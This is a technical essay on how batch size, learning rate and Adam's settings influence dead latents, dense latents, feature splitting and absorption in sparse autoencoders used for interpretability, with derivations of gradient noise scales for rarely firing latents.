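# How batch size and learning rate affect dead latents and feature splitting in sparse autoencoders

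## Sparse autoencoders, their faults, and the settings that train them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a neural network with one wide hidden layer, trained to reconstruct another network's internal activations with only a few hidden units active at once. SAEs are a common tool in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behavior. Researchers hope that each hidden unit, or latent, will match one property of the input that a person can name, such as Korean text or words that begin with S.

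SAEs have well-known defects. Some latents never fire, and others fire on a large share of all text. Some concepts are split across several latents, and some latents miss cases of the concept they otherwise track. Whoever trains an SAE must also choose a batch size and a learning rate, which are not properties of the model under study. If the defects depend on these two settings, then part of what people find in an SAE reflects how it was trained.

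### Why researchers decompose activations

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. A single entry in that list, called a neuron, is a poor unit to study because it can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

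A possible explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. The directions overlap, but this causes little interference as long as few features are present at any one token. If so, the task is to find a large set of directions, called a dictionary, such that each activation vector is roughly a sum of a few of them. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) describes three steps: sample activations from a language model, train an SAE whose weights form the dictionary, and interpret the resulting features.

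Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a layer of 512 neurons, using 8 billion activation vectors and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. A year later, in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and dictionary learning can find interpretable features even without it. Bricken and colleagues left open whether models consist of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. In practice, nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so nobody can check a dictionary against one.

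### Encoder, decoder and loss

Let x be an activation vector of d numbers and let n be the number of latents, usually several times d or more. In the notation of Gao and colleagues, the encoder and the decoder are

z = σ(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

Here z is the vector of n latent activations and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The encoder matrix W_enc is n × d, and the decoder matrix W_dec is d × n. The bias b_pre (d numbers) shifts the input and is added back at the end, while b_enc (n numbers) changes how easily each latent activates. The function σ takes the pre-activation as input and sets most entries of z to zero.

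Latent i thus has two directions of its own: row i of W_enc detects, and column i of W_dec, written dᵢ, reconstructs. The reconstruction is b_pre plus the sum of zᵢdᵢ over the active latents. The loss for one token is

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(z)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. S(z) penalizes latent activity, and the coefficient λ sets the weight of sparsity relative to reconstruction accuracy. Some recipes drop the penalty, and some add a term to reactivate latents that have stopped firing. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of latents active per token. It equals the sum of the latents' firing rates, where a latent's firing rate p is the fraction of tokens on which it is active.

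These equations imply that a latent learns to reconstruct only from the tokens on which it fires. The gradient of the reconstruction error with respect to dᵢ is −2zᵢ(x − x̂), which is zero when latent i does not fire. The detecting direction also gets no gradient from the error on those tokens.

### Four ways to enforce sparsity

The original recipe uses the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of z. The L1 penalty stands in for the number of active latents, which gradient descent can't minimise directly because its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Because L1 also penalises the size of activations, it shrinks them. It also requires a constraint on the length of the decoder columns, since training could otherwise lower the penalty by making z smaller and the columns longer. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers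 now use this version mainly as a baseline.

TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted from Makhzani and Frey, keeps the k largest pre-activations for each token and sets the rest to zero. This fixes L0 directly, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty. But every token gets the same number of latents, regardless of how much content it has.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduces an activation function that keeps the B × k largest activations across a batch of B tokens, instead of the k largest for each token. One token may therefore use a single latent and another more than 80. This makes batch size part of the activation function during training, as well as a training setting. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch-dependent cut-off. That cut-off probably varies little between batches of thousands of tokens, but this is an inference, since Bussmann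 and colleagues trained all their SAEs at B = 4,096.

JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold θᵢ, outputting zero when the pre-activation is below θᵢ and the unchanged pre-activation when it is above. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) train it with a penalty on L0 itself. The loss for any single token is flat in θᵢ, but the average loss over the data is not, so they estimate the slope of that average from tokens whose pre-activations fall in a narrow window around the threshold. The estimate is noisy if the window is too narrow and biased if it is too wide.

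### Four faults

A dead latent is one that has not fired within a stated window. Gao and colleagues use a window of 10 million tokens, and they cite an SAE by Templeton and colleagues in which only 12 million of 34 million latents were alive. Barez and colleagues instead give a firing rate below 0.01% as an example of a cut-off. Under that cut-off, a latent that fires on one token in 20,000 is dead, even though it fires about 500 times in 10 million tokens. Percentages of dead latents from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same window and cut-off.

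Dense latents fire too often. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, apply the term to latents with a firing rate above 0.1. One of their examples, in an SAE for a late layer of Gemma 2 2B, fires on 16% of tokens and affects the model's preference for next tokens that begin with R. In a JumpReLU SAE with about 131,000 latents, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that fewer than 80 (under 0.06%) had very high firing rates. But a single latent with p = 0.5 contributes as much to L0 as 5,000 latents that each fire on one token in 10,000.

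Feature splitting means that several narrow latents represent one broad concept, typically in a larger dictionary. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the SAE has one latent for commas and another for question marks, but none for punctuation marks in general. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) measured a case in *A is for Absorption*, where they found one latent for tokens that start with a lower-case "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They do not regard this as necessarily a problem, since both latents are easy to find and a user may well want the finer distinction. I also would not call a split an error if the model itself represents the two cases separately.

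Absorption is harder to notice. A general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent fires instead. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues examined latent 6510, which appears to detect tokens that start with S. It fires on most such tokens but not on "short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. The decoder direction of latent 1085 contains a component of the "starts with S" direction about a fifth as large as that of latent 6510, but latent 1085 fires on this token about five times as strongly as latent 6510 usually does, so it contributes a similar amount. Switching off latent 1085 reduced the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. Once the researchers had removed the S component from latent 1085, switching it off had no significant effect. Looking only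 at the examples on which latent 6510 fires would not have revealed the gap.

### Batch size, learning rate and the number of updates

Training proceeds in updates. For each one, the program draws B tokens' worth of activations, computes the gradient of the loss for each token, averages the B gradients, and changes the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. B is the batch size. The learning rate, η, scales the change. The token budget is the total number of tokens used in training, so

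token budget = B × number of updates

Training on 500 million tokens takes about 122,000 updates with a batch size of 4,096 and about 3,800 with a batch size of 131,072. Bussmann and colleagues used the smaller batch size, and Gao and colleagues used the larger one for most of their experiments to spread the work over many processors. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) gives a batch size of 32,768 and a default learning rate of 0.0002 that falls to zero over the last fifth of training.

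All three groups use the optimizer Adam, which Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, introduced. It keeps two running averages for every weight. Write g for the averaged gradient of one weight at update t. Then

m_t = β₁m_{t−1} + (1 − β₁)g_t

v_t = β₂v_{t−1} + (1 − β₂)g_t²

The first average, m, tracks the gradient and the second, v, tracks its square. Both start at zero and are therefore too small early on, which Adam corrects by dividing: m̂ = m_t/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v_t/(1 − β₂ᵗ). The weight θ then changes by

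θ_t = θ_{t−1} − η m̂/(√v̂ + ε)

The usual constants are β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 and ε = 10⁻⁸. If ε is negligible, multiplying every gradient by the same positive number leaves the step unchanged, because the factor cancels between m̂ and √v̂. The step is close to η when the gradients mostly agree in sign and size, and smaller when they conflict, because m̂ is then small relative to √v̂.

Kingma and Ba show that Adam's steps rarely exceed the learning rate η. The exception is when a weight's gradient has been zero at every previous update. With the usual constants, the weight can then move by about 3.2η. This matters for SAEs because their latents are inactive on most tokens.

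The bound also limits how far training can move a weight. At a constant η of 0.0003, a weight can move at most about 37 over 122,000 updates, and about 1.1 over the 3,800 updates that the larger batch allows. Weights actually move much less, since many steps cancel, but the larger batch still lowers the limit by a factor of 32 if the learning rate stays the same.

The constant ε is there to prevent division by zero, but it can also affect SAE training. Gao and colleagues observe that averaging over the batch often makes gradients so small that ε is no longer negligible and the cancellation fails. They set ε to 6.25 × 10⁻¹⁰. If a latent fires on one token in a batch of 131,072 and the gradient for that token is 0.001, the average is about 7.6 × 10⁻⁹, already below the usual ε.

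The memory of Adam's averages is measured in updates, roughly 1,000 for v, while the window for declaring a latent dead is measured in tokens. Changing the batch size therefore changes the length of one relative to the other.

| Batch size | Updates in 500M tokens | Updates in a 10M-token window | Tokens in 1,000 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 122,000 | 2,440 | 4.1 million |
| 32,768 | 15,300 | 305 | 33 million |
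| 131,072 | 3,800 | 76 | 131 million |

### Data, loss function or optimizer

A fault in a dictionary may come from the data. If the activations contain a signal present at a large share of tokens, an SAE may need a latent that fires that often to reconstruct them well. Sun and colleagues ask whether such dense latents reflect something in the model or are a by-product of optimization.

The loss function may also cause faults. Chanin and colleagues attribute absorption to it, because firing one latent where an accurate description needs two lowers the sparsity penalty without worsening reconstruction. A perfect optimizer would not remove a fault that comes from the loss function, and might well make it worse.

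The remaining source of faults is the optimizer, including its starting point and the random order of the data. Only faults that come from the optimizer are optimization artifacts, meaning properties of the dictionary that change with the training settings while the data, the architecture and the loss function stay the same. Dead latents are plausibly one of these artifacts. Gao and colleagues found that they make reconstruction substantially worse, so they have no obvious advantage under the loss function. But Barez and colleagues list an overly strong sparsity penalty, which is part of the loss function, as a cause of dead latents, along with poor initial weights.

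The causes can also act together. A feature may be rare in the data, and the optimizer may then fail to learn rare features at one batch size but succeed at another. Comparing two batch sizes also doesn't isolate the effect of gradient noise, because the run with the larger batch makes fewer updates if the token budget is fixed and sees more data if the number of updates is fixed. An experiment that changes only the batch size can show that the training settings matter, but it needs further controls to tell which of these differences was responsible.

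## The theory of gradient noise, critical batch size and learning-rate scaling

A larger batch gives a more accurate gradient but, for a given token budget, fewer updates. *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, 2018) set out what became the standard account of this tradeoff. The account applies to neural networks in general and includes nothing specific to SAEs.

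### The gain from one noisy update

A network with weights θ has average loss L(θ) over the data, and G is the gradient of that loss. The gradients of individual tokens vary around G with covariance matrix Σ, whose diagonal contains the variance of each weight's gradient. Training can only estimate G, by averaging the gradients of B independently drawn tokens. This estimate, G_est, has mean G and covariance Σ/B, so the variance of the noise is inversely proportional to the batch size.

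Suppose the optimizer is plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes the weights by −ηG_est. Expanding the loss to second order around θ gives

L(θ − ηG_est) ≈ L(θ) − ηGᵀG_est + ½η²G_estᵀHG_est

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the loss. Averaging over all batches that could have come up, McCandlish and colleagues get

E[L(θ − ηG_est)] ≈ L(θ) − η|G|² + ½η²(GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B)

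Here tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The noise appears only in the last term, where it raises the loss. It averages to zero in the linear term, but where the loss curves upward, noise in either direction increases the loss.

The right-hand side is a parabola in η. Setting its derivative to zero gives the best learning rate for this one update:

η_opt = η_max/(1 + B_noise/B), with η_max = |G|²/(GᵀHG) and B_noise = tr(HΣ)/(GᵀHG)

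B_noise is the gradient noise scale. Putting η_opt back into the expansion gives the expected fall in the loss:

ΔL_opt = ΔL_max/(1 + B_noise/B), with ΔL_max = ½|G|⁴/(GᵀHG)

ΔL_max is the gain from a step along the exact gradient, G. An update achieves half of this gain when B = B_noise. Doubling the batch size nearly doubles the gain per update when B is far below B_noise, but adds almost nothing when B is far above it, because the gradient estimate is already close to G.

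The Hessian of a large network is too expensive to compute, so in practice researchers assume that the curvature is the same in every direction. H then cancels, which leaves the simplified noise scale

B_simple = tr(Σ)/|G|²

For a single weight whose gradient has a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 1 across tokens, B_simple is 1/0.0001 = 10,000. The formula also applies to the weights of a single latent, but the result changes considerably when the latent rarely fires.

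Estimating B_simple requires only the gradient's length at two batch sizes. The expected squared length of G_est is |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so two measurements are enough to solve for |G|² and tr(Σ). When several processors share a batch, each processor's gradient provides the small-batch measurement and the average across processors provides the large-batch one, with almost no overhead.

### Updates against tokens

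If B_noise stays constant during training, the trade-off for a whole run follows directly. Let S_min be the number of updates that training would need with exact gradients. With batch size B, each update achieves a fraction 1/(1 + B_noise/B) of the maximum, so reaching the same loss takes S = S_min(1 + B_noise/B) updates. The number of examples is E = BS = S_min(B + B_noise), which approaches its minimum, E_min = S_min·B_noise, for very small batches. Hence S/S_min − 1 = B_noise/B and E/E_min − 1 = B/B_noise, and

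(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as E_min/S_min, which they obtain by fitting this curve to complete training runs. In theory, this ratio equals B_noise. A run at this batch size needs twice the minimum number of updates and twice the minimum number of examples.

Suppose an SAE has a noise scale of 32,768 tokens, the same as Anthropic's default batch size. Anthropic believes this batch size is below the critical size for its SAEs.

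| Batch size | Gain per update (share of maximum) | Updates (multiple of minimum) | Tokens (multiple of minimum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 11% | 9 | 1.125 |
| 32,768 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 131,072 | 80% | 1.25 | 5 |

An update with a batch of 131,072 makes 7.2 times as much progress as one with a batch of 4,096. But it uses 32 times as many tokens, so the larger batch needs 4.4 times as much data to make the same progress. With a fixed budget of 500 million tokens, training with the smaller batch makes as much progress as about 13,600 exact-gradient updates, and training with the larger batch makes as much as about 3,050. On these assumptions, the SAE trained with the larger batch would be less trained at the end.

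The noise scale usually grows during training, because G shrinks as the loss approaches a minimum while the scatter between examples remains. It also depends on the learning rate. When McCandlish and colleagues cut the ratio η/B by a factor of 16 partway through a run, the simplified noise scale rose about 16-fold, and it returned to roughly its old value once they restored the settings. They compare η/B to a temperature and explain that a low value lets the weights settle closer to a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is small relative to its noise. A noise scale measured at a badly chosen learning rate is therefore of little use for choosing a batch size.

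### From the 2018 measurements to direct tests

The 2018 paper compared the simplified noise scale with the fitted critical batch size on image classification, image generation, language modeling and games. The two usually agreed to within an order of magnitude, even though they varied by six orders of magnitude across tasks. For an ImageNet classifier, the noise scale averaged 30,000 images over a run and the critical batch size averaged 15,000. For a language model of a type no longer in use, the averages were 150,000 and 100,000 tokens. Agreement was worst for a small autoencoder trained on photographs of house numbers, which had a noise scale of 2 and a critical batch size of 40. McCandlish and colleagues had no explanation for these differences between tasks.

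Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, object that the argument assumes SGD, while language models are trained with Adam, and that nothing suggests the Hessian is a multiple of the identity matrix, as the simplified formula requires. They therefore measure the critical batch size directly. From a saved checkpoint, they start several branches with different batch sizes, scale the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, and train each branch for 2 billion tokens. The critical batch size is the largest one whose loss stays within 0.01 of the loss at every smaller size.

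In OLMo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, the measured critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at about 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or 16.8 million tokens. The simplified noise scale was several orders of magnitude too low as an estimate of the critical batch size, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend.

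Merrill and colleagues then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with a batch that grew from 1,024 to 2,048 documents after 168 billion tokens, and to 4,096 after 503 billion. This run needed 43% fewer updates than one at a constant 1,024 and ended with a slightly lower loss, 2.543 against 2.549. A run at a constant 4,096 used 75% fewer updates and ended at 2.551, so exceeding the critical size early on raised the final loss very little here. Large developers also increase the batch during training. *LIBRA* (2026) cites Llama 3, whose batch went from 4 million to 8 million and then 16 million tokens, but notes that developers still tune such schedules by hand.

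The noise scale did better in a larger set of measurements. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recorded it in 433 training runs of image classifiers, language models and image generators. It followed the general trend of the critical batch size, but was too low for language models and image generators and too high for classifiers. The gap for language models was much smaller than the one Merrill and colleagues reported.

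The estimates disagree partly because the papers define the critical batch size differently. Aach and colleagues allow a 20% overhead in tokens, while McCandlish and colleagues allow the token count to double. By the formula above, a 20% overhead corresponds to a batch of only B_noise/5. Merrill and colleagues instead test whether the loss recovers within a set number of tokens. Aach and colleagues consider this criterion closer to measuring the largest batch that training can tolerate. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) treats the simplified noise scale as a useful intuition about where returns diminish, not an exact estimator.

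SAEs reconstruct their input, as the 2018 autoencoder did, so a noise scale measured on an SAE may also underestimate its critical batch size. This is an inference from other kinds of network, and the error could be much larger or smaller for SAEs.

### The linear rule for plain SGD

When the batch size changes in SGD, the usual rule is to multiply the learning rate by the same factor. Goyal et al. (2017) justify this rule in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD* by comparing k updates on small batches at learning rate η with one update on all k batches combined at learning rate η′. The k small updates move the weights by −η times the sum of k gradients, each computed at slightly different weights. The single large update moves them by −η′ times the average of k gradients, all computed at the starting weights. If these small differences in the weights barely affect the gradients, the two results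 are nearly the same when η′ = kη.

Goyal and colleagues tested the rule on an ImageNet classifier, keeping the number of passes through the data fixed. With a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1, the error rate was 23.60%. They then raised the batch size by a factor of 32, to 8,192. The SAE batch sizes of 4,096 and 131,072 differ by the same factor.

| Learning rate at batch size 8,192 | Error rate |
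|---|---|
| 0.1 (unchanged) | 41.67% |
| 0.1 × √32 | 26.22% |
| 0.1 × 32 | 23.74% |

The assumption fails early in training, when the weights, and therefore the gradient, change rapidly. Goyal and colleagues therefore raised the learning rate gradually over the first five passes through the data; without this warmup, the error in the last row was 24.84%. The assumption also fails when k is too large. The error began to climb once batches exceeded about 8,000 images, and training diverged beyond about 64,000.

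The formula for η_opt also gives a similar limit. When B is far below B_noise, it reduces to the linear rule, η_max·B/B_noise, and for larger batches it levels off at η_max. In the example with a noise scale of 32,768, increasing the batch size from 4,096 to 131,072 raises the best learning rate for SGD by a factor of 7.2, compared with 32 under the linear rule.

An argument from gradient noise also supports scaling η in proportion to B. When η is small, SGD can be approximated by a stochastic differential equation (SDE), which describes continuous motion with random jolts. The variance of the jolts is proportional to η/B, so multiplying η and B by the same factor leaves the equation unchanged. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024) reaches the same rule by requiring only that the final loss stays the same.

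### The square-root rule for Adam

Adam's division by √v, the gradient's recent size, changes the rule. Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*, first show why in a simplified case. Take one weight whose batch gradient has a constant mean ḡ and noise with standard deviation σ, and suppose that the noise is much larger than the mean. Then √v is close to σ, and each update moves the weight by about η/σ times the gradient. After k updates,

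average movement ≈ kηḡ/σ, variance of the movement ≈ kη²

If the batch size is multiplied by κ with the token budget fixed, the number of updates k falls by a factor of κ and σ falls by a factor of √κ. Both quantities then stay the same if η rises by a factor of √κ. SGD would need to raise its learning rate by a factor of κ, but Adam needs only √κ because it also divides by the smaller σ.

The full rule changes Adam's other constants too:

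η′ = √κ·η, β₁′ = 1 − κ(1 − β₁), β₂′ = 1 − κ(1 − β₂), ε′ = ε/√κ

Malladi and colleagues prove that, under this rule, runs with the two batch sizes approximate the same SDE. The error bound grows with κ and η². In their experiments with large image and language models, small-batch and large-batch runs differed by at most 1.5 percentage points in test accuracy and 0.5 in perplexity.

For SAEs, however, the rule breaks down when the batch size increases from 4,096 to 131,072 (κ = 32). With the usual constants, β₂ becomes 0.968 and ε becomes 1.8 × 10⁻⁹, but β₁ becomes −2.2, which makes no sense as the decay rate of a moving average. With the default β₁ of 0.9, the rule's formula for β₁ is usable only up to a tenfold increase in batch size.

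The theorem also requires smooth loss functions, noise that is not too skewed and, most importantly, noise that dominates the gradient. Malladi and colleagues show that no SDE approximation exists when the noise is much smaller than the mean gradient. Then √v is close to |ḡ|, and each Adam step has size about η regardless of batch size. Larger batches mean fewer steps for the same number of tokens, so keeping the same movement per token requires the linear rule, which scales the learning rate in proportion to batch size. *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* adds that a scaling rule can preserve the SDE but change its initial conditions, so preserving the SDE does not guarantee matching runs.

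In the same network, noise can dominate the gradient in some directions while the signal is clear in others. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (Dang, Wen and Malladi, 2026) analyzes a simpler relative of Adam that moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction given by the sign of its averaged gradient. Where noise dominates, the average movement per update grows with √B, so the learning rate should also scale with √B. Where the signal is clear, the sign is already nearly always right and the learning rate should grow linearly with B, so no single learning rate can suit both kinds of direction.

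One experiment tested the idea on a language model by increasing the batch size 16-fold partway through training and the learning rate fourfold, following the square-root rule. This raised the loss. In branches started at points across most of the run, keeping small-batch updates in only the 768 directions of sharpest curvature, out of about 85 million, removed between 35% and 59.5% of that rise. Doing the same in 768 random directions changed it by at most 3%. The experiment used the Muon optimizer, which treats each weight matrix as a whole, so the percentages may not carry over to Adam.

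The way the best learning rate changes with batch size B varies between experiments. If it grows as B^α, the linear rule has α = 1 and the square-root rule has α = 0.5. McCandlish and colleagues found values of α between 0.5 and 1 for Adam, depending on the task, before the best learning rate levelled off. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports α = 0.558 for batches of 256,000 to 2 million tokens. Dang and colleagues searched 216 combinations of scaling rules for a language model trained with Muon and Adam together. The best combination left the learning rates unchanged, while the square-root rule worked best for an image classifier.

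These results don't provide a reliable rule for adjusting an SAE's learning rate when the batch size changes. Going from a batch size of 4,096 to 131,072 would multiply the learning rate by 32 under the linear rule and by 5.7 under the square-root rule, or leave it unchanged if it shouldn't scale with batch size. A fair comparison of two batch sizes therefore needs a separate search for the best learning rate at each.

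### Small batches and Adam's memory

Adam's β₂, like the learning rate, can distort a comparison between batch sizes. Practitioners had long regarded small batches as unstable for language models. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (Marek, Lotfi and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of this instability to β₂, which most people leave fixed when they change the batch size. If β₂ stays fixed and the batch is small, Adam's average of squared gradients covers very few tokens.

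Marek and colleagues propose keeping the half-life fixed in tokens. The half-life is the amount of data after which a gradient's weight in the running average has halved. When the batch size goes from B to B*, this requires

β₂* = β₂^(B*/B)

One study tuned Adam at batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 sequences of 512 tokens, on a language model with 30 million parameters. With a suitable β₂, training was stable even with a single sequence per batch. Every optimizer tested did best at the smallest batch size, and training was less sensitive to a poor choice of learning rate at small batch sizes. The best learning rate grew only about threefold between batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.16, whereas the square-root rule predicts 32-fold growth.

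They also repeated another researcher's experiment, in which batches of 16 and 32 sequences had done worse than batches of 128 and 256. When they rescaled β₂ and changed nothing else, the small batches did as well as the large ones, so the original gap came from leaving β₂ unadjusted.

For an SAE trained with β₂ = 0.999 and a batch size of 4,096, the half-life of Adam's second-moment average is 693 updates, or 2.8 million tokens. Keeping the half-life at 2.8 million tokens with a batch size of 131,072 would require β₂ = 0.9685, and the rule of Malladi and colleagues gives almost exactly the same value. The two rules differ on β₁, which Marek and colleagues found was best left at 0.9.

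Support for rescaling β₂ is good but not uniform. In the searches by Dang and colleagues, the best rule for the language model rescaled β₂, but the best rule for the image classifier did not. Neither rule changed β₁. None of these experiments involved an SAE, so β₂ is a plausible but undemonstrated hidden cause of differences between SAE runs at different batch sizes.

### Equal loss and different solutions

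The noise scale and the critical batch size predict how fast training reaches a given loss. In both the fitted curve of 2018 and the branched runs of Merrill and colleagues, two runs count as equivalent if their losses match. By this criterion, two SAEs that reach the same loss after the same number of tokens have equally good batch sizes, even if one has many more dead latents. A batch size below the critical one is therefore safe for the loss but could still harm the dictionary.

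McCandlish and colleagues explicitly limit their argument to training loss and do not address generalization. They note that choosing the best single step is not always the best way to train, and that if noise is useful, the critical batch size is smaller than the formula gives. Noise could help an SAE, for example by moving the weights out of a poor arrangement of latents, or hurt it by pushing a latent to where it no longer fires. The formula cannot be used to distinguish these cases because it contains only the gradient, its covariance and the curvature at one point.

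The SDE theorem of Malladi and colleagues covers the average of any sufficiently well-behaved function of the weights, not just the loss. Where its conditions hold, two batch sizes connected by the full square-root rule should produce dictionaries with similar average properties. But the theorem only compares batch sizes and does not describe the solutions that either batch size reaches. Its smoothness condition also excludes ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU, whose outputs or slopes change abruptly when a latent switches on or off.

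## What a change of batch size does to a latent that rarely fires

A noise scale for the whole network is a poor guide to how batch size affects a latent that fires once in 100,000 tokens, because such a latent gets no gradient from the reconstruction error on the other tokens. The results below are calculated from the definitions of a batch, a gradient and Adam's update alone, not measured on SAEs. Studies of other networks with rare inputs provide a partial check.

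### Firings per batch

If the B tokens in a batch are independent draws, a latent with firing rate p fires Bp times per batch on average. It fires at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^B, which is close to Bp when Bp is small.

A latent that fires with probability p = 0.00001 per token appears in 4% of batches of 4,096 tokens, nearly always with a single firing. It appears in 73% of batches of 131,072 tokens, with an average of 1.8 firings in those batches. Over 500 million tokens, it fires about 5,000 times at either batch size, but the firings are spread over 4,900 updates with the smaller batch and 2,800 with the larger one.

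| Firing rate p | Batches of 4,096 with a firing | Batches of 131,072 with a firing | Noise scale of the latent (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 199 |
| 0.001 | 98% | 100% | 1,999 |
| 0.0001 | 34% | 100% | 19,999 |
| 0.00001 | 4% | 73% | 199,999 |
| 0.000001 | 0.4% | 12% | 2 million |

Poor shuffling breaks the independence assumption. A latent for Korean text fires many times in a Korean document, so if the whole document lands in one batch, the latent fires in fewer batches but more times in each. The calculation also assumes p is fixed, although p changes as the encoder learns.

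### A noise scale for each latent

The last column of the table comes from applying the simplified noise scale of McCandlish and colleagues to the weights of one latent. Let μ be the mean gradient of these weights on tokens where the latent fires, and s² the total variance around that mean. On all other tokens the gradient is zero. Over all tokens, the mean gradient is therefore pμ and the mean squared length is p(|μ|² + s²), so the variance is p(|μ|² + s²) − p²|μ|². Dividing by the squared length of the mean, p²|μ|², gives

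B_own = (1 + s²/|μ|²)/p − 1

The table assumes s² = |μ|². Even if every firing produced the same gradient (s² = 0), B_own would still be 1/p − 1, because the number of firings varies from batch to batch. The noise scale hardly depends on p when measured in firings instead of tokens. It is about 1 + s²/|μ|² firings, which is two under the table's assumption.

For a latent with p = 0.01, a batch of 4,096 gives 95% of the largest possible gain per update. For a latent with p = 0.00001, the same batch gives 2%, and a batch of 131,072 gives 40%. With a fixed token budget, raising the batch size from 4,096 to 131,072 cuts the common latent's progress by a factor of 31 and the rare latent's by a factor of 1.6. These figures assume plain SGD, a constant B_own, and the best learning rate for each latent separately.

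In practice all latents share one learning rate. *Dynamics of Stochastic Momentum with Sparse Updates in High Dimensions* (Everett and Paquette, 2026) analyzes SGD with momentum in models where each feature is active with a different probability p. At large batch sizes, the curvature of the most frequent feature limits the shared learning rate, so rare features learn slowly. Adam largely avoids this problem by scaling the step of each weight separately.

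A single noise scale for the whole SAE doesn't show how much the noise scale varies between latents. For example, an SAE might have 100 latents at p = 0.01 and 100,000 latents at p = 0.00001, all with the same |μ| and with s² = |μ|². Both groups contribute equally to the variance, but the 100 common latents contribute 99.9% of the squared mean gradient, because each latent's contribution is proportional to p². The pooled noise scale is therefore about 400 tokens, while the rare latents, which make up 99.9% of the SAE's latents, each have a noise scale of 200,000 tokens.

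The weakest assumption here is the value of s²/|μ|². As a latent approaches its best position, the gradients from different firings cancel more, and |μ| shrinks while s² remains, so the ratio grows. At a ratio of 100, the noise scale is about 10,000 tokens for p = 0.01 and 10 million for p = 0.00001.

### How far Adam moves a latent

Now let μ and s² describe a single weight, since Adam treats each weight separately, and let B_own be the noise scale of that weight. The batch gradient has mean pμ and mean square p²μ²(1 + B_own/B). If the latent fires often enough within the memory of Adam's second average, v stays close to this mean square. Ignoring ε, the average movement is then

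movement per update ≈ η/√(1 + B_own/B)

When Bp is far below 1 and all firings give the same gradient, B_own is about 1/p and the latent moves by about η√(Bp) per update. A batch contains Bp firings on average, so the latent moves by about η/√(Bp) per firing. If instead s² = μ², the movement per firing is smaller by a factor of √2. A latent that fires many times in every batch moves by about η per update, or η/(Bp) per firing.

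*Revisiting the Adam-SGD Gap in LLM Pre-Training* (2026) supports this estimate of v. It bounds the mean squared batch gradient for a rare token in a language model's output layer. Like the mean square above, the bound has one term proportional to the token's frequency divided by B and another proportional to the frequency squared. It also has a third term, which has no counterpart in an SAE, because the softmax function gives every token some gradient in every batch.

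Dividing the movement per update by B gives the movement per token, η/√(B(B + B_own)). To keep this constant, the learning rate must be proportional to √(B(B + B_own)). It therefore grows as √B for latents whose noise scale is far above the batch size (the square-root rule) and as B for latents whose noise scale is far below it (the linear rule). *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization* (2021) likewise derives the square-root rule for batches well below the critical size.

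| Firing rate p | Movement per update, B = 4,096 | Movement per update, B = 131,072 | Learning-rate factor that keeps movement per token constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.98η | 1.00η | 31 |
| 0.001 | 0.82η | 0.99η | 26 |
| 0.0001 | 0.41η | 0.93η | 14 |
| 0.00001 | 0.14η | 0.63η | 7.2 |

No single learning rate suits every latent. If the batch size rises 32-fold and the learning rate by √32, a latent at p = 0.00001 moves 79% as far per token as before, while one at p = 0.01 moves only 18% as far. Under the linear rule, the common latent moves about as far per token as before, and the rare one moves 4.4 times as far. At any learning rate, the common latent moves 6.9 times as far per update as the rare one when the batch size is 4,096, but only 1.6 times as far when it is 131,072.

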